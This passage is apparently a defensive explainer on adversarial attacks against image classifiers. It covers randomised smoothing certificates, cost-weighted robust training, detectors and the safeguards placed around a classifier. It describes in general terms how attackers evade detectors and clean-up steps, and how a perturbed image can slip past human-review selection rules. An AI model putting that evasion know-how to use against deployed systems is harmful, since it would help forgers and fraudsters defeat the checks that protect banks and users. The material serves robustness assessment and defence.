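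These methods also take a lot of computation. To save time, Rony and colleagues trained normally for 200 passes through the data and used attacks only in the last 30. Even so, if an attack step takes as long as a training step, the whole run took about 16 times as long as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' L-infinity network used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. At about 20 steps each, generating them takes roughly a billion passes through the generative model before training starts.

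### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof, so a better attack may always lower its figures. Randomised smoothing gives a certificate, a guarantee that no change below a certain L2 norm alters the answer. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
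2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Output the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate the certified radius from the vote shares.

Take an image of a 4, with σ = 0.5, and suppose that 90% of the noisy copies get the label 4. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r, and some of them may lose the label. The worst possible base classifier, the one whose votes change fastest, has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations, so this boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the centre of the cloud. The share of 4s can't fall to a half until the centre reaches the boundary. In general,

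certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winner's share and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter this answer, whatever the attacker knows about the network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate is exact. If the boundary is 0.6 away, as it is between classes A and T in the earlier example, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 88.5% of copies on the original side, and the formula gives the true distance of 0.6. For a neural network, the certificate is usually smaller than the true distance because it must hold for every classifier with the same votes, including the one whose boundary is closest.

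### Certifying against one target

The radius of 0.64 assumes that the other 10% of votes could all belong to one rival. If a particular target t has only a small share, it has further to climb. As the image moves, the correct class's share can fall only so fast and the target's can rise only so fast. The earliest point at which they could meet is

certified radius against t = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_c) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

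where p_c and p_t are the shares of the correct class and the target. With invented vote shares for the image of a 4:

| Label | Share of votes | Certified radius against this label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | (correct label) |
| 9 | 8% | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.09 |

If reading this 4 as a 0 is the only harmful error, the assessor can certify the image to 1.09 instead of 0.64. Withholding the answer unless one label gets more than half of the votes increases the certified distance to 1.55, because an attacker would have to raise the 0 label's share of the votes from 0.1% to 50%. But the attacker may be able to force a refusal with a change of only 0.64.

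In practice, vote shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the calculation has to use a lower limit for the winner's share and an upper limit for the target's. With 1,000 copies, of which 900 vote for 4 and one for 0, and 99.9% confidence in each limit, the general radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. The radius against 0 falls from 1.09 to about 0.87, because a single vote is weak evidence of how rare the label is. With 100,000 copies and the same shares, the radius against 0 rises to 1.07. Certifying against a rare target therefore takes many more copies, and each copy requires a full pass through the network.

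The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies the vote and then deploys the base network has no guarantee. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

### Putting costs into training

The cost matrices described earlier can focus training on the harmful pairs of true class and wrong label. The simplest way is to aim the attacks used in adversarial training at harmful targets and give more weight to those with higher costs in the matrix.

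Zhang and Evans used proofs instead of attacks. For each training image and each wrong label t, their method calculates m_t, a lead over t that the correct class is guaranteed to keep under any change within the budget. If m_t is negative, the method cannot rule out the error. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + α × log(1 + sum over t of C_ct × exp(−m_t))

where C_ct is the cost of giving an image of class c the label t, and α sets how much the costly errors matter relative to ordinary accuracy.

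The check forger's matrix shows the effect for an image of a 3. This example uses invented guaranteed leads and omits the other digits.

| Wrong label | Cost | Guaranteed lead | Cost × exp(−lead) | Share of the training pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | −0.5 | 6.6 | 27% |
| 8 | 25 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 55% |

Training works hardest on the 9, although the method can already rule that error out, and ignores the 2, which is the easiest error to force but earns the forger nothing. (The shares add up to 96% because of the 1 inside the logarithm.)

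Training a classifier against selected errors is useful because some errors are much harder to rule out than others. In Zhang and Evans' L-infinity tests on small networks, this training substantially reduced the share of cases in which the selected errors could not be provably ruled out, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. For the L2 norm, Xin and colleagues use randomized smoothing, and they train and certify with radii that count only the labels that would be harmful mistakes.

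A network can score well on such a test simply by outputting the harmful label less often. A digit classifier that almost never outputs 9 is very hard to push into a false 9, but it also misreads real 9s. The assessor should therefore check accuracy on unperturbed images of the target class as well as overall accuracy.

### How far proofs lag behind attacks

On large networks, certified radii can be much smaller than the distances at which attacks succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3.0. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, the best network still labelled 31.3% correctly under attack at 3.0. The 19-point difference at 3.0 is only a rough measure of the gap, because the two results come from different networks and smoothing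 has improved since 2019.

The noise level also limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the radius can't exceed about 1.9, even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph has an L2 norm of about 28, and the base network has to learn to classify images despite it.

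The main drawback of a provably robust network can be poor classification rather than a loose proof. This is almost the entire drawback of one small network, trained to make proofs easy, in RobustBench's L-infinity ranking for CIFAR-10. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the proof is nearly exact. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the leading network in the same ranking labels 73.71% correctly under attack.

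A proof of robustness under one norm also guarantees little under another. The small network's certificate covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. No single value can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, so the certificate also covers every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 8/255. That is 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

### Detectors and input clean-up

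Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and inspect or alter its input. A detector is meant to recognise attacked images and reject them. A clean-up step, such as blurring, compression or rounding, is intended to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

Both kinds often look excellent against attacks that ignore them. An attacker who knows about a detector D, which raises an alarm when its score exceeds τ, can add it to the problem:

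minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and D(x + δ) ≤ τ

An attacker who must evade a detector as well as fool the classifier needs a change at least as large as before, but the detector may not make the attack much harder. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detectors, in several cases by including the detector in the attack's loss function.

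Clean-up steps tend to fail because they block the gradient without removing the weakness. Rounding, for instance, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually run the real clean-up step to compute the output and substitute a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. They can average the gradient over many runs if a defence adds randomness. Rony and colleagues describe how these methods broke a series of defences by 2018, while Madry's adversarial training survived.

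Additions inside the network have failed in the same way. One entry in RobustBench's L-infinity ranking adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. Its robust accuracy appeared to be 71.28% but fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples made using the original network. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the block slightly reduced robustness. For this reason, Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they classify an image. They make exceptions for defences with concrete guarantees, such as smoothing.

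Clean-up in document processing has the same weakness, since converting a page to black and white removes faint changes but not flipped pixels.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary images, about 92% of its alarms are false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second look. A detector that careful attackers can evade may still catch careless ones, who seem to be the majority, judging by the cropped and blurred phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found. A detector should count towards the targeted distance only if the attack used to measure that distance also had to evade it.

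### Safeguards outside the classifier

No current classifier resists every small change to an image, so the procedures around a classifier matter at least as much as its robustness in preventing a specific harmful error. These procedures add conditions that the attacker must meet or remove some of the rewards of a successful attack.

If two readings must agree, an attacker has to force matching errors in both. For example, if two fields on a page can be forced separately with perturbations of L2 norm 2 and 3, forcing both takes a norm of √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6. The gain is bigger when the errors that are easy to force differ between the fields, as with an amount written in digits and in words. A second model that reads the same pixels is a weaker check, because an attack computed on one network can also force the chosen label on others. Where possible, the second reading should come from different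 evidence, such as the customer's own record of the payment or a staff card at the door.

A limit on automatic decisions removes the reward for some errors. In the earlier example, a forger could turn a 3 into a 5 at a distance of 1.2 (a loss of 4) or into an 8 at 1.4 (a loss of 25). If the bank stops paying automatically on readings above 7, the classifier is just as easy to fool and the nearest profitable error is still at 1.2, but the worst loss within a distance of 1.5 falls from 25 to 4. The forger may respond by sending more checks, so the limit should also apply to the total per account and per day.

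Human review of high-value cases works well when the reviewer sees the original beside the classifier's answer, but an attack can keep a case from being selected for review. If the rule is to review every amount above $1,000, and the amount comes from the classifier, a $9,000 invoice that the classifier reads as $900 never reaches the reviewer. Content filters have the same weakness, because the attacker wants the image to go unflagged. The selection rule should therefore use information that the image can't change, or some cases should go to review at random.

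Random checks are much better at catching repeated attacks than single attacks. If staff look at a random 1% of the images a filter lets through, they have a 1% chance of seeing any one forged image, but a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100.

| Safeguard | Targeted errors it catches | Targeted errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading from other evidence | A false amount or name in one place only | Facts recorded only once, or errors forced in both places |
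| Limit on automatic decisions | One large payment, or access to the most sensitive rooms | Many small gains, and harmful content that passes as harmless |
| Human review of high-value cases | A large amount that the page doesn't show | A large amount read as a small one, or a face the reviewer doesn't know |
| Random checks | Missed detections that an attacker repeats | A single attack that needs to work only once |

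All four safeguards send some cases to people, so an attacker who wants delay or confusion can force disagreements and refusals on purpose. Any wrong answer will do for this, and the attacker only needs to move the image as far as the nearest refusal, which is often closer than any harmful label. An operator who adds a refusal option should measure the distance to the nearest refusal too, and have enough reviewers to handle a sudden surge of cases.
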